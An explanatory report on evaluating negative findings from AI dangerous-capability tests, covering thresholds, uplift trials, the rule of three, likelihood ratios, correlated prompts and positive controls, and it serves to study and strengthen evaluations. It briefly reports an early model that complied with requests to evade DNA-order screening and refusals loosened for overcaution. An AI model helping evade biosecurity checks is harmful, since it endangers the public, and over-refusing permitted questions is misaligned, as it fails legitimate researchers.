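# Reporting, valuing and budgeting negative findings from AI safety evaluations

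## What counts as a negative finding, and who has to act on it

In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published the results of its safety tests on a new language model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Its evaluators had looked for signs that the model could replace the rare experts a team would need to design a new biological or chemical weapon. In the *System Card* (2026) that accompanied the model, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that it could not. Suppose an evaluator tells the committee deciding whether to release the model that the tests found no dangerous uplift. What has the committee learned?

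Readers may learn a great deal from a negative finding, or nothing, depending on how hard the evaluators looked and whether their tests would have detected the danger had it been there. A team that spent months on trials with dozens of specialists can report the finding in the same words as a team that asked the model a few questions in one afternoon.

### Evaluations and thresholds

A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, to inform a decision about risk. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) argue that an evaluator should know who will use the answer, and for what, before writing any test questions. The next step is a threat model, which describes who might do what kind of harm with the system. The evaluator uses it to identify the capabilities such a person lacks, then asks at what level the model would supply them. In the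 paper's running example, a decision maker worries that software developers with no security training could use a model to attack critical infrastructure where they work. These developers already know the premises and can program, so neither skill is worth testing. The evaluator should instead test whether the model could help them move unnoticed from one machine to the next inside the network.

Most tests for dangerous capabilities take one of three forms. A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which is easy to rerun on every new model. In red teaming, specialists try to get harmful help out of the model and then judge how good the help was. A human uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't, to measure how much more a person can do with it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a small trial that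 Anthropic ran. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic was the only one of the seven companies the institute compared that reported such a trial.

A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a developer or regulator has said it will act. Developers set out their thresholds, and the consequences of reaching them, in public policies called safety frameworks. Anthropic's framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the scarce expert talent that limits the development of new ones. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 above CB-1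 and below CB-2. It therefore gave the general public Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with blocks on risky biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted users could apply for Mythos 5.1 itself. Because the model had not reached CB-2, Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous Fable model.

OpenAI calls its lower level High and its higher level Critical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's November 2026 decision to place its GPT-6.2 models at High for biology and chemistry and at Critical for cybersecurity. For biology, the only negative finding OpenAI's evaluators could still make was that the models had not reached Critical. Anthropic's evaluators are in the same position with CB-2. The threats at these higher levels are harder to imitate in a test.

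Gekker and colleagues want everyone to agree during test design on what would count as crossing a threshold, because disagreement at the assessment stage does far more damage. Current practice is looser. When Anthropic judged a later model, Mythos 5.2, to be below CB-2 in November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what higher score would have changed it. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall judgement of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of one of its earlier system cards. That may be a more honest way to treat messy evidence, but it makes the threshold less clear when an evaluator reports that a model falls below it.

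### Null results, inconclusive results and negative findings

People say "we found nothing" when they mean any of several things, and the differences matter to whoever must act.

A null result comes from a test that detected no effect, or none distinguishable from chance. Suppose ten people attempt a planning task with a model's help and ten without it, and three succeed with the model and two without. Chance could easily produce a difference of one person. Calling this a null result only describes the data.

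An inconclusive result is a null result from a test too weak to support a negative finding. The trial with twenty people is a good example. Suppose the model raises the success rate from 20% to 50%. With ten people in each group, a standard statistical test (Fisher's exact test at the 5% level) would detect this increase only about 13% of the time, so the evaluator would usually report no significant uplift despite the real effect.

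A negative finding is a supported conclusion that a danger is absent or below a stated level. If the same trial had 200 people in each group, and 42 succeeded with the model and 40 without it, the observed uplift would be one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval running up to about nine. If the developer had said beforehand that it would act at fifteen points, the evaluator could conclude that uplift on this task, for people like these, is below the threshold. A committee could then check the stated level, task and population against the threat it has in mind.

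A negative finding can be a list of things the model still does badly, rather than a null result. The Mythos 5.2 trials did find effects, according to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes. Thirteen of the sixteen participants in one scenario, and fourteen of the sixteen in another, said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept misjudging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Anthropic based its conclusion that the model fell short of CB-2 on those failures. It had reasoned the same way two months earlier in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which referred to weaknesses that the company considered disqualifying for CB-2.

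Anthropic uses the word "inconclusive" more widely, for doubtful signs of danger as well as for negative results that nobody should trust. On a test of running a covert influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusals scored in the range that the company associates with danger. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and used simulated people as targets.

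### Sensitivity and specificity

Whether a null result can support a negative finding depends mainly on the test's sensitivity, which is the probability that it detects the danger when the danger is present. Specificity is the probability that it reports no danger when the danger is absent. Suppose an evaluator could run a test on a hundred models, knowing in advance that fifty had a dangerous capability and fifty did not.

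| | Danger present (50 models) | Danger absent (50 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Test raises an alarm | 40 correct alarms | 5 false alarms |
| Test stays silent | 10 missed dangers | 45 correct silences |

The "danger present" column gives the sensitivity, 40 out of 50 or 80%. The "danger absent" column gives the specificity, 45 out of 50 or 90%. Both numbers are needed, because a test that never raises an alarm has a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of zero. It would always give a developer clean results, whether or not the danger was present.

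A test's sensitivity also depends on the size of the danger. The twenty-person trial had a sensitivity of 13% to a jump from 20% to 50%, and it would be more sensitive to a larger jump and less sensitive to a smaller one. In AI, the "danger present" column is usually blank because nobody has a set of fifty models with a known ability to help build weapons. Evaluators therefore have to argue for their test's sensitivity by other means, or leave it out.

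### Who has to decide

The developer's release committee, meaning whoever in the company decides on a launch, can release the model, hold it back or release it with restrictions. It has little time, because companies typically have only days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned launch, according to Righetti's February 2026 essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an outside evaluator's view of such a schedule. SecureBio got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and a final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio's testing still led OpenAI to change the model. With the separate filtering system switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the checks on orders for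 synthetic DNA, while earlier pre-release models had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all such requests.

A regulator must decide whether to accept a developer's own negative finding, ask for more evidence or require tighter control over who may use the model. Anthropic names California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the rules it answers to. Regulators mostly read about tests that other people ran, so they depend on what those people chose to write down.

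A funder, such as a government, a foundation or a group of companies, decides whether to pay for another test, a larger one or a test of something else. METR's essay suggests that companies could pool money for large trials, or that government AI safety institutes could run them. Funders can be tempted to see a trial that found no danger as a waste of money.

An outside auditor has to decide whether to vouch for someone else's conclusion, which takes more than agreeing with it. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique from September 2026, found it unlikely, on the public evidence, that the model crossed CB-2. But the reviewers pointed out that Anthropic's determination relied heavily on what may have been fewer than ten experts, three of them for chemical weapons. They also suspected weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to bring out the model's full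 capabilities. They estimated that the human participants in an RNA sequence design task had between two and ten times the model's resources. If they are right, the test was less sensitive than it looked. As far as Anthropic disclosed, no third party had checked its biological and chemical claims. The reviewers asked that, at the very least, an outside assessor see the unpublished data and take responsibility for a public conclusion.

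### Why a clear "no" has become harder to get

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) warns against treating a model's success at choosing the right answer from a list as proof that it can produce the answer unaided, which is harder. Likewise, a model that can spot errors planted in a published laboratory protocol may not be able to rescue a user's failed experiment. High scores on these easy tests could therefore never show that a model was dangerous, but for some years low scores could help to show that it was not, because a model that could not even recognise the correct answer was unlikely to coach a novice through the real procedure.

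Companies can largely no longer cite low scores on biology benchmarks as evidence against biological risk. Until recently they could point to models scoring worse than experts, as the METR essay recounts, but in early 2025 the models began to overtake the experts. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* reports that scores on several older tests had by then stopped improving. SecureBio found that by late 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra, with its biology filters off, answered about 61% of the Virology Capabilities Test correctly, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. High scores do not prove that a model is dangerous, since in a 2025 laboratory trial novices with AI help did not do significantly better overall than novices with the internet alone.

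Harder questions are a partial remedy. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks had stopped being informative, but a set of difficult ones still distinguished stronger models from weaker ones. That is useful, though it does not show that any of the models is harmless. There is also a limit to how hard the questions can get. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* argues that once a model outperforms the best scientists, those scientists can no longer supply the correct answers needed to mark it.

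One way round this is to score models against real experimental results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory OpenAI test built on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, in which the model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a given hypothesis. It is not obvious what score would count as safe. When evaluators can no longer use expert performance as a yardstick, they rely on human trials and specialists' opinions, and their decisions become closer calls. Anthropic wrote that placing Claude Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, below CB-2 was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

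### Ignoring a sound finding, believing an unsound one

Decision makers can therefore ignore a sound negative finding, and keep restrictions or pay for precautions that the evidence no longer supports. They can also believe an unsound one and release a model without the protection it needs. Gekker and colleagues say that the design of a test can create both dangers. An evaluation that misses a critical capability leads to risky decisions, and one that is too strict holds back useful models and may reduce the trust evaluators will need when they find a real risk.

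Too much caution harms people who have done nothing wrong. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. The fault lay in a filter, not in how anyone read an evaluation, but the effect on a biologist whose harmless question is refused is the same.

False reassurance, an all-clear that the test was too weak to support, is harder to notice because nothing happens at first. More testing cannot always fix it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that when a harm is rare enough, no feasible number of clean trials provides informative evidence of safety. Other faults may appear only in real use; *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI agents relying on outdated information. A committee that puts off considering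 such faults until it has a longer run of clean pre-release tests may still be waiting when the model is retired.

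## How much a clean result proves

AdvBench, a public set of prompts that ask a model for harmful help, contains 520 prompts. A model that refuses all of them could still produce harmful outputs often enough to matter. If a model gave harmful help in response to one in every thousand such requests, it would still refuse all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

An evaluator can calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be and how far a clean result should shift a decision maker's opinion. Both calculations are short, but they rely on assumptions that often don't hold in real tests.

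### Zero events in n trials

Let p be the model's true rate of harmful outputs on prompts like these. If every prompt carries the same chance p and the outcomes are independent, the model gets through one prompt safely with probability 1 − p, and through n prompts with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

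With n = 520, this gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one harmful output in 174. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no harmful outputs would have been less than 5%.

A good approximation needs no computer. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives 0.58% for 520 prompts and is accurate enough when there are more than about 30 trials. With ten trials it gives 30%, but the exact bound is 26%.

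Doctors have relied on the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, offered it as a reminder to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for radiologists to inject. The old agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in its first 167. Under the rule, the upper bound on the new agent's reaction rate is 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate, so the clean record cannot show that the new agent is as safe as the old one.

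Researchers can also use the rule to decide how large a study should be. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned to follow 1,250 patients because a clean result would put the rate of liver problems below 2.4 per 1,000. The researchers expected about 16 cases from other causes, so they added a comparison group.

The standard error bar for a percentage is badly misleading for a clean result, because its formula multiplies the observed success rate by the observed failure rate. When either rate is zero, the error bar has no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show this happening on a real benchmark with 20 questions. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals in their simulations contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a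 Bayesian one, and consider the exact interval somewhat too wide. For a safety claim, an interval that is slightly too wide seems a less serious mistake than one that is too narrow.

### An upper bound is not an estimate

A bound of 0.57% is an upper limit, not an estimate that the model fails once in 174 requests, and the true rate may be far lower. Companies that report drug side effects have met the same problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators' use of the rule of three can make a side effect that never occurred in the trials look more common than it is.

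Winkler and colleagues prefer to combine the data with what people already know. Suppose a radiologist expects the new contrast agent to be about as risky as the old one, and is 95% sure that its reaction rate is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, that 95% limit falls to 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the data alone. But the result depends heavily on the starting opinion. After only ten clean trials, starting assumptions that statisticians regard as neutral give 95% limits anywhere from almost zero to 24%. An evaluator testing for a new dangerous capability has no record as good as the old agent's to start from, so it seems better to publish the bound from the data alone and let readers apply their own starting opinions.

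Using the upper bound as a cautious estimate can also understate a risk. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Calculating with the upper bound on the false-positive rate gave her roughly a 2% chance of having the disorder, while a more realistic rate gave about 5%.

### How far a clean result should change an opinion

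To weigh a clean result, the decision maker must compare two possibilities. Let p1 be a rate of harmful outputs that would count as dangerous, and p0 a rate that would be acceptable. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

[(1 − p1) / (1 − p0)]^n

The decision maker multiplies the odds of danger by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, by Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs, applies this formula to safety benchmarks. In Kaur's main examples, the acceptable rate is half the dangerous one. If the dangerous rate is 1 in 1,000, a dangerous model passes all 520 prompts 59% of the time and an acceptable model 77% of the time. The ratio of the two is 0.77, so a clean result should lower a 50% suspicion that the model is dangerous only to 44%. If the dangerous rate is 1 in 100, the ratio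 is 0.07 and the suspicion falls from 50% to about 7%.

Kaur turned the formula round to find how many clean, independent trials an evaluator needs before making claims of different strengths.

| Claim after a clean result | Dangerous rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of danger are halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A dangerous model would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
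| Odds of danger fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds of danger fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

An evaluator can state an upper bound after any number of trials, though a bound from ten trials will be useless. A committee should decide which of the other claims to insist on by how serious it would be to be wrong, and Kaur gives a separate rule for this. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts, which is enough for every claim in the first column but only the weakest in the second.

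The harm rates at the top of the table are assumptions. Nobody knows how often a given model would help someone make a weapon, and the rate depends on the prompts and on who grades the answers. A grader who counts borderline replies as harmful raises the rate, and may move a category of harm one column to the left. An evaluator who can't justify choosing a particular column can still report the upper bound, which needs no assumed rate.

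### A clean sheet against a single failure

A single harmful output is stronger evidence than a clean result only when the harm is rare. Kaur calculated that for 520 prompts, the two are equally strong when the dangerous rate is about 1 in 750. At that rate, a clean result divides the odds of danger by 1.4, and a single harmful output multiplies them by 1.4. When the dangerous rate is higher, the clean result is the stronger evidence. With 100,000 prompts, the two are equally strong at a rate of about 1 in 144,000.

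One failure in 520 prompts is evidence of safety when the dangerous rate is above about 1 in 375. At a dangerous rate of 1 in 100, the dangerous model would fail about five times on average and the acceptable one between two and three times, so a single failure looks more like the acceptable model. This reasoning works only because Kaur assumes that the acceptable model also fails, at half the dangerous rate. As Kaur also points out, if the question is whether a model can produce a working weapon design at all, one reproduced success is close to decisive, and no number of refusals can outweigh it.

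### Where more prompts stop helping

Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the most that an evaluator could feasibly run. Under that limit, a clean result can't even halve the odds of danger if the dangerous rate is below about 1 in 72,000. To cut the odds tenfold, the rate must be above about 1 in 22,000. A developer who could run a million independent trials would lower these boundaries tenfold. Still, the number of trials required grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm, and evaluators will run out of different prompts before they run out of computing time. Kaur does not say that any particular biological or chemical danger lies below these boundaries. If one does, Kaur advises looking for other evidence instead of building bigger benchmarks for it.

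The boundary applies to tests that rely on a rare event turning up by chance. A failed attack by skilled people can be much stronger evidence. Suppose that a team of experts would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds of danger fall ninefold after one attempt. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to match that at a dangerous rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, one failed attempt cuts the odds by only a third. Evaluators therefore have to use a positive control to measure how often their attack succeeds when the danger is present, and also measure how often it succeeds when the danger is absent. They must also count the whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages, because each message is adjusted to the last reply and so the messages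 are not independent.

Another way around this limit is to deliberately make the rare event more common, then correct the estimate to account for that. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by showing why one reply per prompt is not enough. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 replies to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

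Drawing 10,000 replies every time takes a lot of compute, so researchers altered the model's internal activations to make it less safe and sampled from the altered version. They then weighted each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered one. If a harmful reply is a hundred times as likely from the altered model, it counts as a hundredth of a harmful reply. This method, called importance sampling, let them estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful replies 95% of the time.

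This is an improvement, but it estimates the rate for only one request at a time, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the rate by several orders of magnitude. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators may not have.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how the worst requests in a small test get worse as the test grows, then extends the trend. Its misuse forecasts for 90,000 requests, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a clean result on a small test will not hold in a larger one, but a factor of ten is a wide margin when the model is near a threshold.

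### When 520 prompts are not 520 trials

The sample sizes in the table assume independent trials, but benchmark writers often start from a few templates and reword each one many times. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so each extra version adds less information than an independent trial would.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If each group contains m prompts and the correlation within a group is ρ, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Leslie Kish's 1965 work and explains that the error bar widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

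If AdvBench's 520 prompts came from 52 templates with ten versions each, and results within a template had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9 and the effective sample about 274. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 1.1%, instead of the 0.57% for 520 independent prompts. Kaur warns that this shortcut is only rough and recommends a beta-binomial model, which represents the correlation directly. For this example it gives about 0.8%, which is still weaker than the 0.57% bound.

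Correlations in real benchmarks can be much higher. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial machines, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and results on questions that share a rule have a correlation of about 0.9. Accounting for this clustering reduces the effective sample size to around 130 and raises the margin of error from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5. Repeated replies to the same prompt are also correlated. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), researchers collected 2,400 replies, 20 for each prompt, and calculated that they were equivalent to 407 independent ones.

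Asking an AI grader to mark each answer repeatedly adds little information, because its ratings of the same answer are correlated. On one set of tasks in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same answer were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. If the correlation between ratings is ρ, no number of repeated ratings can be worth more than 1/ρ independent ratings, which is two when ρ is 0.5.

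Reports often omit the information readers need to make the correction. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not say how many were harmful. That number would have been more useful because users receive individual responses.

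Independent prompts are not enough if they are unlike the requests the model will receive. Kaur compared two benchmarks with about 9,000 real conversations and found the benchmark prompts three times as similar to each other as to the conversations. Real attackers may write more like the benchmark writers than ordinary users do, but there is no large public collection of attackers' requests to check this against. Strictly, the 0.57% bound applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts.

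### Testing for absence

In an ordinary significance test, the researcher assumes that there is no effect and looks for evidence against that. Evaluators who want to report that a capability is absent need to start from the opposite assumption. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a one-sided test. The evaluator assumes that the model succeeds at the dangerous task at least as often as the threshold rate, and rejects this only if there are too few successes to be compatible with it.

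With a threshold of 1% and the usual 5% error rate, 299 trials without a success are enough to conclude that a model's success rate is below the threshold. An evaluator who wants to allow for one success needs 473 trials. The larger test is often the better choice, because a model can be well below the threshold and still succeed occasionally. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 trials would pass the 299-trial test only 74% of the time, but the 473-trial test 92% of the time.

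Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings had too few trials for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied. Under the definitions used here, those results are inconclusive, although their publishers reported them as negative findings.

Stopping as soon as the answer is clear would save money, but an evaluator can't do this by recalculating an ordinary 95% bound after every trial and stopping when it looks good. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such a bound is valid only for a number of trials chosen in advance. Checking after every trial creates many chances for the bound to look good by luck.

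Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which is designed for repeated checking. The evaluator updates the likelihood ratio after every trial and stops when the ratio passes a preset limit. Suppose the dangerous rate is 1%, the acceptable rate is 0.1%, and the evaluator clears the model once the results are 20 times as likely under the acceptable rate. This takes 332 trials if the model never succeeds. Each success multiplies the ratio by ten in favor of the dangerous rate, and offsetting it takes about 255 more clean trials. If the results become 20 times as likely under the dangerous rate, the evaluator stops and raises the alarm. An acceptable model would need a little over 400 trials on average, whereas a test with a fixed number of trials would need 628 to keep error rates at or below 5% in both directions. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of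 up to 40% when the capability is truly absent.

The choice of sequential method matters a great deal for rare events. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a bound that remains valid however the evaluator decides when to stop. This general-purpose bound does not use the fact that results vary very little when failures are rare, so showing that a rate is below 1% with it would take about 32,000 clean trials.

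Evaluators also test for many dangers at once. If a model had ten dangerous capabilities and each test had a 5% chance of missing the one it was looking for, the chance of missing at least one would be about 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi suggest standard corrections for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. For ten capabilities and a threshold of 1%, it raises the number of clean trials required for each capability from 299 to 528.

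Comparing two models' rates of harmful outputs takes more prompts than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. Kaur estimates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful outputs from 1% to 0.5%. A developer with a few hundred prompts may be able to show that the new model's rate is low, but can't show that it has improved on the old model's.

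### Trials with people

Each observation in a human uplift trial is a person or a team and takes hours or days of work, so samples are small. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) collected the public trials of language models on harmful tasks. One trial on planning biological attacks had 15 teams, with four to six in each condition, and its result was "not significant". Other non-significant results came from trials with eight, ten and 25 people per condition.

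A difference can be large and still not be statistically significant. In one of the Anthropic trials on the list, participants using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as those without it, and this difference was not significant either. A decision maker who read that result as "no uplift" would ignore an apparent 70% improvement.

The usual safeguard is to plan for power, the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect the trial would detect with a chosen power, commonly 80%. Vaccaro and colleagues want evaluators to choose the smallest effect that would matter for safety and plan for at least 95% power to detect it. They argue that 80% is too low because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm.

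High power makes a null result more informative, but the result still shows only that the evaluator did not detect uplift. An equivalence test checks directly whether the effect is small enough to ignore. In the common version, which *Multiple testing* (2026) describes, the researcher chooses a margin and runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise larger than the margin and one to rule out a fall larger than the margin. Only a rise matters for uplift, so the evaluator needs only the first test, and can claim a negative finding if the upper bound on the uplift is below the margin.

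Suppose that 5% of people can complete a task without the model, and that the model really makes no difference. The table shows how many people each group needs to exclude a rise of a given size in the completion rate, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| Rise to exclude | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points (5% to 25%) | 15 | 26 |
| 10 points (5% to 15%) | 59 | 103 |
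| 5 points (5% to 10%) | 235 | 412 |
| 2 points (5% to 7%) | 1,469 | 2,571 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of people needed. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of an effect that would matter for safety, which corresponds to the top row here. A developer who worries about a doubling from 5% to 10% needs about sixteen times as many people as in that row. The margin therefore affects the number of people needed far more than the power does, and evaluators should choose the margin before they see the data.

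The figures come from a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when successes are rare. With 59 people in a group and a 5% success rate, the evaluator expects only about three successes. A careful team would check the plan by simulation and probably recruit more people. It would also need more people if the model had a small, tolerable effect. If the true rise is three points, the team needs about 153 people per group to exclude a 10-point rise.

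Two participants can change the conclusion of such a trial. If three of 59 succeed in each group, the upper bound on the uplift is about 6.7 percentage points, so the evaluator can exclude a 10-point rise. If five succeed with the model and three without it, the bound is about 11 points, and the trial is inconclusive. Neither difference is statistically significant, but only the first result supports a negative finding.

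Vaccaro and colleagues seem to disagree with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi about testing for several effects at once, but both recommendations make it harder to declare a dangerous model safe. Vaccaro and colleagues warn against strict corrections because these can hide real risks. A stricter test produces fewer alarms when an evaluator is looking for uplift, but fewer all-clears when the evaluator is trying to show that there is none.

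*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, ten times as strict as the usual 5%. This is a sensible guard against reporting effects that aren't there. But an evaluator who used it in an uplift trial and treated every non-significant result as reassuring would miss dangerous models more often than at the usual 5% level. The guidelines also recommend reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals, which would show readers how large an effect the trial had failed to rule out.

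*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried its protocol on volunteers, argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, because nobody was using them for a single yes-or-no decision and researchers would learn more by describing how people worked with the model. The first reason is hard to accept now that developers choose safeguards according to whether a model has crossed a threshold. The second is stronger. A trial with ten people per group can't exclude a 10-point rise, but watching those people may show where the model misled them, and that can be useful evidence as long as the evaluator doesn't present it as a measured absence of uplift.

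## How to show that the test would have found the danger

A smoke alarm is silent when there is no fire, and also when its sensor has failed. The owner can tell the difference only by exposing it to smoke, because the test button on many alarms checks the battery and the siren but not the sensor.

An evaluator who reports that a model showed no dangerous capability has the same problem, because nobody has measured the sensitivity of most AI tests. The calculation in which one failed attack by experts cut the odds of danger ninefold assumed that the experts would succeed against 90% of dangerous models. An evaluator can measure this rate instead of assuming it by using a positive control, which means running the test on cases known to contain the danger and counting how many it detects. Kaur notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that laboratories routinely build reference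 models that could serve as positive controls, but almost none report the detection rate.

A few runs can't establish that a test is sensitive enough. If a test detects nine of ten planted cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 61% (the 95% lower confidence bound). At that sensitivity, and with the same 10% rate of false alarms, a clean result would cut the odds of danger by a factor of 2.3 instead of nine. To show with the same confidence that sensitivity is at least 90%, the evaluator needs 29 detections in 29 runs, or 45 in 46.

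Airports and computer security teams have planted threats in their own systems for years. Their results are a reason not to assume a detection rate of 90%.

### Fictional threats in X-ray images

Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. The system also records misses, so the airport can calculate each screener's hit rate, or sensitivity, for planted images. The images also keep screeners in practice, since people get worse at spotting things they rarely see.

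In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering almost 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. While the average hit rate was below 90%, about 100 images per screener were enough for a rough comparison between screeners. As the average rose, screeners' scores bunched near the top, so the airport needed more images to tell them apart. It is unclear whether the screeners had become better at their job or had only learned to recognise the images.

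The same airport also recruited people to try to get real prohibited items past the screeners in covert tests. Screeners who did well on planted images were more likely to find the real items, but screeners overall found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. One reason may be that some planted images look artificial; an earlier study at an international airport put the share at about a third. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who catches 90% of planted images should not be expected to catch 90% of actual threats.

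Difficulty affected detection even more than realism did. The odds that a screener found the item were about one-eighth as high in the hardest covert tests as in the easiest. An airport could therefore greatly change the sensitivity it reports by choosing which items to plant.

### Covert tests of checkpoints and guards

A covert test includes the whole procedure, such as bag searches and pat-downs, and the tester records whether staff find the item. Several American results are public. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sent investigators into government buildings with batons, pepper spray and multipurpose tools containing knives. *Federal Protective Service* (2025) gives the results, along with those of the guard service's own tests. In a separate investigation, GAO carried a prohibited weapon into veterans' medical facilities. The Department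 of Homeland Security keeps its airport results classified, but officials described one set to ABC News in 2015.

| Where | Who reported it | Tests | Items detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| European airport, cabin bags | Buser and colleagues | 1,184 | 79% |
| US federal buildings, auditors' tests | GAO | 27 | 14 |
| US federal buildings, internal tests | GAO | 488 | about half |
| US airport checkpoints | ABC News | 70 | 3 |
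| US veterans' medical facilities | GAO | 30 | 0 |

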